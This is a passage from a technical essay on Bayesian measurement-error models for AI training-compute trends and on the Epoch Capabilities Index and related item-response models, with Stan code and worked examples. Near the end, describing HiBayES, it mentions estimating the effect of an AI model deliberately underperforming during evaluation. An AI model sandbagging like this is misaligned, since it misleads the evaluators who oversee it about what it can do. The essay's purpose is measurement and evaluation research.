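  real<lower=0> sigma_x;  // spread of the true values
  real a;
  real b;
  real<lower=0> sigma_y;  // scatter of capability
}
model {
  x ~ normal(mu_x, sigma_x);       // prior on the true values
  w ~ normal(x, tau);              // measurement line
  y ~ normal(a + b * x, sigma_y);  // outcome line
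}
```

The vector x is declared under `parameters` because nobody observes it, so a dataset of 200 models adds 200 unknowns. The prior line describes how true values vary between models, with an average and spread that Stan estimates from the data. The measurement line connects each true value to its reading. The outcome line is the old regression with x in place of w, so b is now the slope on true compute. If tau is tiny, the measurement line holds each x at its reading, and the program reduces to ordinary regression.

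### A program for the compute trend

On a chart of compute against date, compute is the outcome. The trend line then serves as the prior on the true values, and the model block contains the two equations for truth and reading almost word for word. This version also gives each model its own τ and each laboratory an offset for shared error:

```stan
data {
  int<lower=0> N;                     // models
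  int<lower=0> K;                     // laboratories
  vector[N] t;                        // years from mid-window
  vector[N] w;                        // recorded log compute
  vector<lower=0>[N] tau;             // 0.30, 0.61 or 0.91
  array[N] int<lower=1, upper=K> lab; // laboratory number
  real<lower=0> tau_lab;              // size of shared errors
}
parameters {
  real a;
  real g;
  real<lower=0> sigma;
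  vector[N] x;
  vector[K] off;
}
model {
  a ~ normal(24, 3);
  g ~ normal(0.5, 0.5);
  sigma ~ normal(0, 1);
  off ~ normal(0, tau_lab);
  x ~ normal(a + g * t, sigma);   // trend
  w ~ normal(x + off[lab], tau);  // measurement
}
```

The three values of tau correspond to Epoch AI's labels Confident, Likely and Speculative. Without the offsets, the last two lines are `x = pm.Normal("x", a + g * t, sigma)` and `pm.Normal("w", x, tau, observed=w)` in PyMC, and `x = numpyro.sample("x", dist.Normal(a + g * t, sigma))` and `numpyro.sample("w", dist.Normal(x, tau), obs=w)` in NumPyro.

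In the earlier example of 20 models from four laboratories, the shared errors had a standard deviation of 0.3 OOM. With `tau_lab` set to that value and σ known, the growth rate in the model with offsets has a standard error of 0.060 if the laboratories take turns and 0.106 if they follow one another. A regression with a separate starting level for each laboratory gave 0.060 and 0.24 in the same two cases. The prior on the offsets gives a smaller standard error in the second case because the model still uses comparisons between laboratories, while allowing for their uncertainty.

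An offset could also represent a real difference, since some laboratories train larger models than others. Adding the offset to the trend line instead of the measurement line would model it that way. Both versions give the same growth rate but different estimates of the true compute of the laboratory's models, and we cannot tell from the readings which version is right.

Offsets can also vary by estimation method. Epoch AI's database records the method, so `lab` could index the methods instead. An analyst might fix the offset at zero for figures that developers reported and estimate it for hardware-based figures. Estimates inferred from benchmark scores need more than a constant offset, because their bias can grow with release date.

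### Integrating out the true values

An analyst who only wants the growth rate can remove the true values from the program. Write m for the trend's value at a model's date. Averaging the probability of the reading over every possible true value gives

∫ N(w | x, τ²) N(x | m, σ²) dx = N(w | m, σ² + τ²)

where N(w | m, v) is a normal density with mean m and variance v. One line now replaces the trend and measurement lines:

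```stan
w ~ normal(a + g * t + off[lab],
           sqrt(square(sigma) + square(tau)));
```

If every model has the same τ and there are no offsets, only the sum σ² + τ² matters, and the program gives practically the same growth rate and interval as least squares.

*Missing Data and Other Opportunities*, which reworks a chapter from McElreath's textbook *Statistical Rethinking*, fits both forms to divorce rates in 50 US states, each with a known standard error. The slope on median age at marriage was −0.54 with the true rates integrated out and −0.55 with them kept as parameters, and the scatter was 1.12 and 1.13, respectively. Only the second form estimates each state's true rate.

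A third fit ignored the errors and gave a slope of −0.98. Its wider prior on the intercept probably explains most of the difference from the other slopes, so the result need not contradict the rule that independent error in the outcome leaves the slope right on average. That prior had a standard deviation of 50, and the fit put the intercept at 36. The fits that allowed for error used a prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10, and put the intercept at 21. Combining the estimate of 36 with the tighter prior would lower it to about 23, and the slope would change with it.

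The same mistake would be much worse on a compute chart. If t were the calendar year, the intercept a would be log compute in the year 0, or about −1,290 for a trend of 0.65 OOM a year. The `normal(0, 10)` prior that Stan's example puts on the intercept would then force estimated growth down to about 3% a year. Counting t from the middle of the window prevents this.

Keeping the true values can also slow sampling. In *Some Aspects of Measurement Error in Linear Regression of Astronomical Data*, Kelly (2007) found that his sampler could get stuck when the measurement errors were large relative to the scatter. A draw with a small σ puts every true value close to the line, which makes the next draw of σ small too. Errors in frontier compute data may be this large relative to the scatter, because one of Epoch's frontier trends has a residual spread of only about 0.31 OOM. The integrated form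 avoids the problem but isn't always faster. In Stan's example of rounded weights, keeping the unrounded values as parameters was about twice as efficient per iteration.

### One posterior by hand

Suppose the trend puts a model's log compute at 25.3, with a scatter σ of 0.4, and its database record is 26.0 with the label Likely, so τ is 0.61. The weights are 1/0.16 = 6.25 for the trend and 1/0.372 = 2.69 for the reading. The posterior mean is

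(6.25 × 25.3 + 2.69 × 26.0) / 8.94 = 25.5

and the standard deviation is 1/√8.94 = 0.33. The record of 10²⁶ FLOP becomes a best estimate of about 3 × 10²⁵. On the reading alone, the chance that the model used more than 10²⁶ would be 50%, but the posterior puts it at 7%.

The posterior mean lies a fraction σ²/(σ² + τ²) of the way from the trend to the reading, so it depends heavily on the label:

| Label | τ | Weight on the reading | Posterior | Chance that compute exceeds 10²⁶ |
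|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.30 | 64% | 25.7 ± 0.24 | 15% |
| Likely | 0.61 | 30% | 25.5 ± 0.33 | 7% |
| Speculative | 0.91 | 16% | 25.4 ± 0.37 | 5% |

In a full fit the position of the trend is uncertain too, which makes these posteriors slightly wider.

### Models that really depart from the trend

Some models are far from the trend because their developers chose to train them differently, and the program pulls those towards the line too. GPT-5 is a likely case. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* argues that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5 because the company was concentrating on post-training, the stage that refines a model after its main training run. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, continuing the pattern of earlier GPT releases would have required about 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining.

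Suppose a trend with a σ of 0.4 predicts 10²⁷ FLOP for such a model, while an analyst estimates 10²⁶ and labels the estimate Likely. The posterior mean of log₁₀ compute is then 26.7, or 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the analyst was right, the program's estimate is five times too high and hides most of the model's departure from the trend. Whether GPT-5 is an outlier depends on what counts as training compute. Epoch AI counts only the final training run, but thinks OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included.

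The pull still improves accuracy on average if the scatter and the errors are normal. With a σ of 0.4 and a τ of 0.61, the typical error in a model's log compute falls from 0.61 to 0.33. The pull also doesn't distort the growth rate, since the integrated form gives the same rate without estimating any model's true compute.

But it would be a mistake to publish the pulled values as a cleaned dataset and fit a new trend to them. They lie only 0.22 OOM from the line on average, although the true values scatter by 0.4. With 20 models over five years, a regression on the cleaned values would give a standard error of 0.032 OOM a year instead of the correct 0.107. Correcting for measurement error in this way would cause the same kind of false precision that critics expect from ignoring it.

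If large departures are plausible, the analyst can replace the normal scatter with a Student t distribution, which gives extreme values more probability:

```stan
x ~ student_t(4, a + g * t, sigma);
```

The 4 is the number of degrees of freedom, and smaller numbers mean heavier tails. A departure of more than 5σ happens about once in 1.7 million models under a normal distribution and about once in 130 under this one. The next table shows how much of a reading's distance from the trend remains in the posterior mean, with σ fixed at 0.4.

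| Distance of the reading from the trend | τ | Distance kept, normal scatter | Distance kept, heavy-tailed scatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 OOM | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| 1 OOM | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| 2 OOM | 0.61 | 0.60 | 1.04 |
| 2 OOM | 0.30 | 1.28 | 1.79 |

Heavy tails therefore help most when the reading is both extreme and precise. They would barely change the example based on GPT-5, moving the posterior mean from 26.7 to 26.6.

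With heavy-tailed scatter, the program would also treat a typing error that puts a model 2 OOM from the trend as a real outlier. Putting the heavy tails on the measurement line instead, with `student_t(4, x, tau)`, would make the program discount extreme readings. The readings alone rarely show which choice is right. Heavy-tailed scatter also leaves more uncertainty about each model. For the imprecise reading 2 OOM from the trend, the posterior standard deviation is 0.59 instead of 0.33. The integral over true values no longer has a simple formula, so the program has to keep those values as parameters.

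When an analyst suspects that a well-known model is an outlier, it is better to add the evidence for that suspicion to the program. For example, Epoch's argument about GPT-5 draws on OpenAI's priorities and budget. An analyst who finds this argument convincing can give GPT-5 a smaller τ, or its own prior that doesn't depend on the trend.

### Separating error from scatter

The program takes τ from labels because it cannot estimate τ from the data alone when all readings in a compute trend are equally precise. In the integrated form, the data determine only the sum σ² + τ². If that sum is 0.25, a σ of 0.4 and a τ of 0.3 fit exactly as well as a σ of 0.3 and a τ of 0.4. If the analyst declares tau a parameter, Stan will still return a posterior for it, but the priors will determine the split between error and scatter.

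A shared drift is even harder to detect. Adding a term `delta * t / 5` to the measurement line, with `delta ~ normal(0, 0.3)`, allows for drift in the records over a five-year window. The posterior for delta is then almost the same as its prior, regardless of the data, and the growth rate becomes correspondingly less certain.

When compute is the explanatory variable, error in measuring it can affect the slope. Reiersol (1950), in *Identifiability of a Linear Relation between Variables Which Are Subject to Error*, worked out when data can determine a line if both variables contain error. *Estimating a bivariate linear relationship* (2012) explains the normal case by counting unknowns. The model has six (the mean and spread of true compute, the intercept, the slope, and the sizes of the two error terms), but normal data provide only five numbers to estimate them from (two means, two variances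 and a covariance).

In the earlier example, capability rose by 0.4 for each OOM of compute. These three sets of values produce exactly the same distribution of readings and capability scores:

| True slope b | Spread of true compute | τ | Scatter of capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 0.89 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0 |

If τ is unknown, even data on a million models would not help an analyst choose between the possible slopes. Supplying τ leaves five unknowns for the five numbers the data determine, so the measurement-error program in Stan's guide can estimate the slope. A user suspected an identification problem in the guide's example in *Measurement error*, a post on Stan's forum, but the version above avoids it by taking τ as data.

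We can also estimate τ from repeated readings. Joseph (2013), in *Errors-in-variables models in stan*, simulated 30 units, measured ten of them three times each, and estimated the size of the error as a parameter. This design estimates τ with a standard error of about 16%, and measuring all 30 units three times would reduce this to 9%. For training compute, a repeated reading would be a second estimate of the same model's compute by another method, and 20 models with two estimates each would also give a standard error of about 16%.

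The second estimate has to be independent of the first. If both are based on the same assumed utilisation, they will be close to each other even when both are wrong, and τ will look too small. The true value also has to stay the same between readings. Joseph, who had weighed frogs, warns that they sometimes urinate while being handled, which lowers their weight between readings. The same problem would arise for compute if one estimate included fine-tuning and the other left it out.

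*Identification of Linear Regressions with Errors in all Variables* (2014) explains that means and covariances describe a normal distribution completely, whereas other distributions have features such as skewness that can help determine the slope. Reiersol showed that one explanatory variable with a non-normal distribution is enough. In practice, these features provide little information about AI models, because estimates of skewness from a few dozen readings are very noisy. They can also mislead, because a program with heavy-tailed scatter and normal errors can separate σ from τ only by relying on the assumed shape of the tails.

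### Why the true values need a fitted prior

Leaving out the line `x ~ normal(mu_x, sigma_x)` to avoid assumptions brings back the attenuation that the program was meant to remove. Stan then uses a flat prior, under which every true value is equally plausible before the reading. Given its reading w, x is then normally distributed around w, as in Berkson error rather than classical error, so the true value is as likely to be above the reading as below it, however extreme the reading is.

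Kelly points out that if all the errors are the same size, the best-fitting line under a flat prior is the ordinary least-squares line, so "nothing is gained". Bartlett and Desmond (2023), in *Marginalised Normal Regression*, derived the bias and then tested the priors on simulated data. A flat prior makes the slope too small and the scatter too large. In the running example it would give a slope of 0.32 and a scatter of 0.21, compared with true values of 0.40 and 0.20. With a normal prior whose mean and spread come from the data, the slope is

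b̂ = Cov(w, y) / (Var(w) − τ²)

which in the example is 0.256 / (0.80 − 0.16) = 0.40.

The true values don't have to follow a normal distribution for this to work. Bartlett and Desmond generated true values from uniform, triangular and exponential distributions and varied the slope, scatter, sample size and error size over a wide grid. Even in the worst cases, the average bias with a single normal prior was at most about one posterior standard deviation. A mixture of up to ten normal distributions rarely improved the results.

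The prior on the true explanatory values is easy to omit, and both Joseph's program and the one in the forum post omit it. This does little harm in Joseph's example, where the true values vary so much more than the errors that attenuation would be under 10%. Frontier compute data don't vary that much relative to their errors, so omitting the prior can bias the fit more.

In Kelly's simulations, least squares could also look more precise as the explanatory variable got noisier, but in the running example, error in compute slightly widened the interval for the slope. Small errors narrow the interval if true compute explains less than half of the variation in capability, and widen it if true compute explains more. The share explained was about 38% in Kelly's data and 72% in the running example. When the relationship is weak, an analyst who ignores measurement error gets an interval that is centered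 on the wrong value and narrower than exact data would give.

Release dates require another change to the prior. Suppose the outcome line includes date, to separate compute from algorithmic progress, but the prior line remains `normal(mu_x, sigma_x)`. The program then compares the error with the spread of compute over the whole window, although only the spread at a given date counts. In the five-year example, where true progress is 3.2 times a year and least squares estimates 6.1, this program would estimate 5.2. Stan describes the remedy, which is to regress the true values on other variables that contain no error, such as the date:

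```stan
x ~ normal(a_x + g * t, sigma_x);
w ~ normal(x, tau);
y ~ normal(a + b * x + c * t, sigma_y);
```

The prior should describe the models in the dataset, not all models. Kelly shows that selecting cases by their recorded explanatory variable does not bias the regression if the errors in the two variables are independent. An analyst studying how capability depends on compute may therefore keep only models with recorded compute above 10²⁴ FLOP. The same cut-off can bias a compute trend, because compute is then the outcome. The likelihood must then account for the probability that a model with given values would have passed the cut-off, and the programs above do not include this.

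### When the labels are wrong

All these corrections depend on the τ values the analyst supplies. The values used here come from the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's documentation, but *Data on AI Models* says only that Likely records are accurate "within a factor of 10x". If that range covered 99% of Likely records, their τ would be 0.39 instead of 0.61. Epoch AI's *Changelog* shows that an update added the 90% definition, so some older labels may reflect a different standard.

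The effect of a wrong τ depends on the question. Suppose 20 readings scatter around a trend by 0.73 OOM, all with the same label, and the model from the worked example is one of them. Whatever τ the analyst assumes, the growth rate has a 90% interval from 3.0 to 6.7 times a year. Everything else changes:

| Assumed τ | Implied σ | 90% range of true values around the trend | Posterior for the reading of 26.0 |
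|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.66 | 12 times either way | 25.9 ± 0.27 |
| 0.45 | 0.57 | 8.8 times | 25.7 ± 0.35 |
| 0.61 | 0.40 | 4.5 times | 25.5 ± 0.33 |
| 0.70 | 0.21 | 2.2 times | 25.4 ± 0.20 |

The last row has the smallest uncertainty because its assumed error is the largest. The program then attributes nearly all the scatter to error, so it places every model close to the trend. Choosing a large τ to be safe can therefore produce false confidence about individual models.

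Refitting with several values of τ is the simplest way to measure this dependence. When the labels differ, the analyst can multiply every tau by the same factor k, run the program with k at 0.5, 0.75, 1 and 1.25, and report how the result changes. Another option is to make k a parameter:

```stan
k ~ lognormal(0, 0.3);
w ~ normal(x + off[lab], k * tau);
```

This prior gives k a 90% chance of lying between about 0.6 and 1.6. The posterior for every other unknown then includes the uncertainty about the labels.

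With several labels in the dataset, the readings provide some evidence about k. If σ is 0.4 and the labels are right, readings should scatter around the trend by 0.50 OOM for Confident records, 0.73 for Likely ones and 0.99 for Speculative ones. If the real errors are half as large, the figures would be 0.43, 0.50 and 0.61. With 25 models per label, each figure could be estimated to within about 14%, which is enough to distinguish 0.99 from 0.61 for Speculative records. The test assumes that σ is the same for every label, which is doubtful because many Speculative records are for very large models from secretive developers, and these models may follow the trend more or less closely than the rest.

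With a single label, the posterior for k is the same as its prior, so adding models to the dataset cannot reduce the resulting uncertainty. In the algorithmic-progress example, a prior that gives τ a 90% chance of lying between 0.3 and 0.5 produces an interval of about 2.2 to 4.2 times per year.

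## Capability as a latent quantity read by many benchmarks

GPT-4's capability has no definite value, unlike the number of operations used to train it, which exists even though OpenAI hasn't published it. A benchmark score gives the percentage of tasks solved on a single test, and most tests become too easy for new models within a few years. To track capability for longer, analysts assume that each model has one underlying ability, treat every score as a noisy measurement of it, and use a statistical model to define the scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI compares to an IQ test, works this way.

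### The item response formula

Item response theory comes from educational testing, where examiners needed to compare students who had taken different exams. In the ECI, AI models are the students and benchmarks are the exams:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

Here p is the expected score, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI explains the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty (145.4). WeirdML, which tests models on writing code for unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, while ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21.

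| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

Under this formula, the odds of success, p/(1 − p), equal exp(α(C − D)), so ten more ECI points multiply the odds by 2.2 on WeirdML and by 8.2 on ARC-AGI, whatever the model's starting score. A model that scores 50% on ARC-AGI would score 89% with ten more points and 98.5% with twenty more. Epoch AI says that in theory equal gains in ECI should be equally impressive at any level. That depends on the S-curve having the right shape, since a different curve could produce nearly the same ranking with different gaps between models.

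Models that take several tests make it possible to compare the tests' difficulty. GPT-5 mini, run at medium reasoning effort, has an ECI of 142 in Epoch AI's data. It scored 78% on OTIS Mock AIME, a test in the style of a school maths competition, and 19% on the much harder FrontierMath. Results like these show how far apart the tests are in difficulty, which lets researchers place an older model that took only the easier test on the same scale as a newer one that took only the harder test.

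### The Rosetta Stone version

The ECI grew out of the capability scale that Ho and colleagues built in 2025. After dropping models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, they had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. From these they estimated a capability for each model and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark.

The fit used least squares with a mild penalty on large parameter values. In Bayesian terms, least squares corresponds to assuming normally distributed errors with the same variance for every score, and the penalty corresponds to a normal prior on the parameters.

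The scores cannot determine all of these values. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves C − D unchanged, so the predictions stay the same. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by convention, giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The choice of scale is harmless, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit, but an unknown τ leaves the true slope on compute in doubt.

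A bigger weakness is that least squares assumes every score is equally noisy. It treats a five-point miss at a score of 97% like one at 50%, although scores near the top have less room to vary. It also gives a noisy benchmark as much weight as a consistent one.

The error bars on this scale measure how sensitive the fit is. Ho and colleagues drew them by moving a model's capability until the loss, the total that the fit minimises, had risen by 5%. If the errors in the scores are independent and normal with variance s², an ordinary 90% interval ends where the loss has risen by 2.7s². With 1,324 scores and about 250 fitted values, the total loss is about 1,070s², so a 5% rise is about 54s². The rise grows roughly with the square of the distance moved, so these bars are more than four times as wide as a 90% interval. Adding scores for unrelated models would widen them further, because 5% of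 a larger total is a larger rise. A reader who took the bars for confidence intervals would therefore think the scale much less precise than it is.

Some evidence suggests that the scale captures more than the scores that went into it. Ho and colleagues compared it with METR's time horizon, which is the time skilled humans need for tasks that a model completes at a given success rate. Their scale explained 85% of the variance in the log of the time horizon. The median was 62% among the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data for the same comparison.

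### The Bayesian version

Epoch AI announced a new version of the index on 4 November 2026. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry and Álvarez, 2026) gives two reasons for the change: better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between models.

The formula for the expected score is the same as before. What is new is a description of how actual scores vary around it. A score can't fall below 0 or rise above 1, so Epoch AI uses a beta distribution, which stays within those limits, and sets its spread to

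standard deviation of a score = 2σ_b √(p(1 − p))

where σ_b is the noise of benchmark b for a model with an expected score of 50%. The noise shrinks towards either end of the scale, and each benchmark has its own σ_b. In Stan, the core of the model takes three lines:

```stan
vector[N] p = inv_logit(alpha[bench] .* (C[llm] - D[bench]));
vector[N] k = inv(4 * square(noise[bench])) - 1;
score ~ beta(p .* k, (1 - p) .* k);
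```

`N` is the number of scores, `llm` and `bench` record which model and benchmark each score belongs to, and `k` controls how tightly scores cluster around their expected value.

This noise has the same shape as the sampling error of a test with 1/(4σ_b²) unrelated questions, or 39 questions for an illustrative σ_b of 0.08. If the benchmark has 500 questions, sampling error accounts for only about 8% of the variance. The rest comes from differences in harness, contamination and the like, and from real strengths and weaknesses of particular models. So σ_b mixes measurement error with real variation, and one score for each model on each benchmark is not enough to separate the two. The residuals of a compute trend similarly mix τ with σ.

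Epoch AI fits the model on a raw scale, with these priors:

| Quantity | Prior | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Uniform from −50 to 50 | None |
| Difficulty | Uniform from −50 to 50 | Difficulties sum to zero |
| Slope | Lognormal with a median of 1 and a spread learned from the data | Slopes multiply to 1 |
| Noise σ_b | Lognormal with a median and spread learned from the data, the median starting from a guess of about 0.1 | Below 0.5 |

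The two constraints on difficulties and slopes fix the location and scale using an average over all benchmarks, whereas the older version used WinoGrande alone.

The priors on capability and difficulty are nearly uninformative, while those on slope and noise share information across benchmarks. If a benchmark has few useful scores, the program assumes that its slope is close to the typical one. This matters for new, very hard benchmarks. Suppose the best models all score about 2% on one. A slope of 0.21 would put the benchmark's difficulty 19 ECI points above those models' capability, and a slope of 0.08 would put it 49 points above. The scores fit both cases almost equally well, so the prior on the slope largely determines the estimated difficulty. Ho and colleagues suspected that this ambiguity led their least-squares fit to overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks.

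After fitting, Epoch AI converts every posterior draw to the published scale:

ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C_Sonnet) / (C_GPT-5 − C_Sonnet)

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at exactly 130 and GPT-5 at exactly 150 in every draw, so neither has an interval. Every other model's published ECI is the mean of its draws, with a 90% interval for its position relative to these two anchors.

Capability, difficulty and slope are strongly correlated in the posterior, because raising a benchmark's difficulty together with the capabilities of the models that took it leaves the predictions almost unchanged. A standard sampler needed about 12,000 draws in each of its four chains. Epoch AI now does a short pilot run to learn the correlations, and then 1,000 draws per chain are usually enough. It also checks that the separately started chains end up with nearly the same distribution.

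### Comparing two models

In September 2026, two months before the change, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 an ECI of 162.5 (90% interval 159.3 to 165.8) and GPT-5.5 Pro an ECI of 161.7 (90% interval 159.0 to 164.9). The intervals overlap almost entirely. If the two errors were independent and normally distributed, there would be a 61% chance that Claude Fable 5 was really more capable.

But the errors are not independent. A mistake in the difficulty of a benchmark that both models took moves both estimates in the same direction, and so does a mistake about an anchor. If the correlation between the errors were 0.8, the chance that the model with the higher estimate is ahead would be 74%. Two separate intervals contain no information about this correlation. With a posterior, the analyst counts the draws in which one model is ahead of the other, and the shared errors cancel within each draw. Anyone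 who looked only at the overlap between the intervals would be too cautious, which is an exception to the claim that noisy data lead to overconfidence.

Some of the intervals from before the change were also very lopsided. Qwen3-Max had an ECI of 143.8 and an interval from 140.5 to 157.8, which extends about 14 points above the estimate but only about 3 below it. At the upper limit, Qwen3-Max would have been close to the best models released in the following six months.

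### Perfect scores

The beta distribution can't produce a score of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI raises scores of zero to 0.1% and lowers perfect scores to 99.9% before fitting. The resulting Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is sensitive to how perfect scores are adjusted, according to *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026).

A small calculation shows where such sensitivity comes from. Take a benchmark with a slope of 0.21 and a noise of 0.08, and suppose that a model's only result is a perfect score on it. The capability that makes this score most likely depends on the clipping:

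| Perfect score recorded as | Best-fitting capability, in points above the benchmark's difficulty |
|---|---|
| 99% | 18 |
| 99.9% | 23 |
| 99.99% | 25 |

The model's answers are the same in all three rows. The clipping rule also does not account for the length of the test, although a perfect result on 30 questions is weaker evidence than one on 1,000. A binomial likelihood would use the number of questions and need no clipping, but on its own it would account only for sampling noise.

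In the real index, a model's other scores limit the error in its estimated capability, because Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its normalised scores are between 10% and 90%. The risk of error is greatest for the most capable models, which have the most scores near 100%.

### What one score reveals

An error in a score turns into an error in capability the same way it turns into an error in inferred compute, through division by the steepness of the curve, here αp(1 − p). With Epoch AI's formula for the noise, this gives:

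SE(C) = 2σ_b√(p(1 − p)) / (αp(1 − p)) = 2σ_b / (α√(p(1 − p)))

If ARC-AGI and WeirdML both had a noise of 0.08, the errors would be:

| Score | Error on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) | Error on WeirdML (slope 0.08) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 points | 4.0 points |
| 80% | 1.9 | 5.0 |
| 95% | 3.5 | 9.2 |
| 99% | 7.7 | 20 |

Scores below 50% mirror these, so a score of 5% is as uninformative as one of 95%. Benchmarks that models have nearly solved provide little information about capability because the curve flattens faster than the noise shrinks. Precision is proportional to 1/SE² and adds up across independent scores, so matching the precision of one score of 50% would take about five scores of 95%, or 25 scores of 99%.

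A steep benchmark is therefore very informative, but only for a short time. In November 2026, *The Epoch Brief* reported a record ECI of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). With the slopes and difficulty in Epoch AI's example, a model with that ECI should score 99.8% on ARC-AGI and 91% on WeirdML. The error in the ECI estimated from each score would be about 15 points for ARC-AGI, where the formula is only a rough guide, and 7 for WeirdML. WeirdML, the shallower benchmark, is less precise for most models but can still measure this one.

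How precisely a saturated benchmark measures capability also depends on whether its noise shrinks as scores approach 100%. *A benchmark is a sensor* makes the same calculation with a simple model of the ECI but assumes that the noise stays constant. For the hardest tier of FrontierMath, it converts a score of 50% to an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75 and a score of 95% to 176 ± 4. These conversions imply a slope of about 0.20 and noise of about 0.04. If the noise shrank as Epoch AI assumes, the error at 95% would be 1.7 points instead of 4.

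Epoch AI's assumption suits sampling error, which shrinks near 100%. Constant noise may be closer to the truth for errors from broken questions, which can keep a strong model's score down however capable it is. The ± 0.75 at a score of 50% also looks too small, because the tier has only about 50 problems and sampling error alone would give about 1.4 points. A likely explanation is that the noise estimate comes from the gaps between scores and the curve, and many models have scored close to zero on this tier, where gaps can only be small.

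Adding up precision also requires the errors on different benchmarks to be independent. Ten scores that each have an error of 1.5 points would together give an error of 0.48. But a model trained heavily on code is likely to beat its curve on every coding benchmark at once, so those scores share an error, just as compute estimates can share drift. If the errors had a correlation of 0.3, the combined error would be 0.93, nearly twice as large. The three lines of Stan treat scores as independent once capability is known, so the ECI's interval can be too narrow for a specialised model.

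### One ability or several

If capability is a single scale, a more capable model should have a higher expected score on every benchmark, because every benchmark's curve rises with capability. Ho and colleagues did not claim that this is literally true, and chose one number mainly for simplicity. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, their predictions explained an average of 81% of the variance, but the errors followed a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software bugs, and some did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests understanding of images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues considered this weak evidence that Anthropic trains more for coding and Google DeepMind more for images.

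A single capability scale is harder to fit to people and AI models together. Most people get nearly everything right on ARC-AGI but score close to chance on GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions. Many AI models do the opposite, so no single ordering of the two benchmarks by difficulty fits both groups.

A four-axis version of the index, built in PyMC in 2026, replaces the one capability with four skills and includes people as test-takers, in groups that range from average people to committees of experts. The expected score becomes

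p = f + (1 − f) / (1 + exp(−(β₁θ₁ + β₂θ₂ + β₃θ₃ + β₄θ₄ − D)))

Here the θs are a test-taker's skills, and the βs, which must be positive, are the weights of those skills on the benchmark. The floor f is the score from guessing, such as 0.25 on a test with four options per question. The skills affect the score only through their weighted total, so a strong skill can make up for a weak one. The builders named each of the four skills based on the benchmarks that depend most heavily on it: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (carrying out long tasks), and legacy question-answering.

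The new model predicted held-out scores far better than a single axis did, with a cross-validation score about 1,000 higher (uncertainty 33). This is strong evidence against one scale for people and AI models together. It is weaker evidence against a single index for AI models alone, since much of the gain may come from tests that are easy for people and hard for AI models.

The extra axes require a lot more information than the data contain. Only 6% of the cells in the table of test-takers and benchmarks are filled, and the average test-taker has about six scores for estimating four skills. There are also many more ways to change the parameters without changing the predictions. The analyst has to fix a zero and a unit even with one axis, but four axes can also be mixed, for instance by replacing two skills with combinations of them and adjusting the βs to match, as long as the βs stay positive.

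Separate runs of the sampler at first settled on two different sets of axes. The builders added a strict ordering of some human groups, so that an expert is at least as good as a skilled generalist at everything, but this alone did not remove the split. They also added a mild expectation that each release in a family, such as Claude Opus, improves on the one before it, and by more after a longer gap. With both assumptions, all the runs agreed on the axes, and the predictions improved by about 107, with an uncertainty of 18.

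Even then, four of the ten runs reached a different solution from the other six. The two solutions fit the scores equally well but differ on the human groups and on 18 older or smaller AI models. The best AI models have probably passed the average person in fluid intelligence in the majority solution, but they have not in the minority solution. More draws from either group of runs would not show which solution is right, and an interval calculated from the majority alone leaves out the minority solution.

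For some skills, the estimates come almost entirely from the priors. The eight benchmarks that best define legacy question-answering have no results for models released after mid-2024. A current model's position on that axis therefore comes from the assumption that new releases improve on old ones, and the builders left this axis out of their forecasts. The same assumption affects other axes where scores are scarce, so a trend fitted to the estimated skills would partly reflect the improvement built into the prior. The Bayesian ECI avoids this circularity because it makes no assumption about release dates.

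Even though the data are so thin, the four-axis model's predictive intervals are too wide rather than too narrow. If they had the right width, actual scores would be spread evenly over the percentiles of their predicted distributions, but the scores bunch in the middle. Even with intervals this wide, a single solution of the model can still understate the uncertainty about what the scores mean.

### Noise within one evaluation

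The ECI and its four-axis extension use one score for each test-taker on each benchmark. HiBayES, the UK AI Security Institute's multilevel model, uses the individual results that make up a score and aims to explain variation within an evaluation. An analyst can add terms for the software around the AI model, whether the AI model was deliberately underperforming, or the date of the run, and estimate how much each changes the success rate. Conventional methods such as t-tests make it hard to separate these effects, and evaluators often average over some of them.

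The two approaches would work well together. If HiBayES estimated that a score of 62% had a standard error of 4 points from the choice of questions and the randomness of answers, the index could use that as a known error for that score. σ_b would then cover only the remaining variation, which includes the model's real strengths. However, this requires results for individual questions, and developers often publish only the final percentage.

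Detailed results would also help with the bias from using best scores. Epoch AI publishes one ECI per model, based on the model's best score on each benchmark. If five settings all have a true score of 50% and the slope is 0.21, taking the best of their results overstates capability by about half an ECI point on a 500-question test and 1.6 points on a 50-question test. Taking the best score is reasonable for an index of what models can do, because much of the difference between settings is real, as when a model does better by reasoning for longer. But using best scores still favours models that people have tested more often.

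### Who chooses the benchmarks

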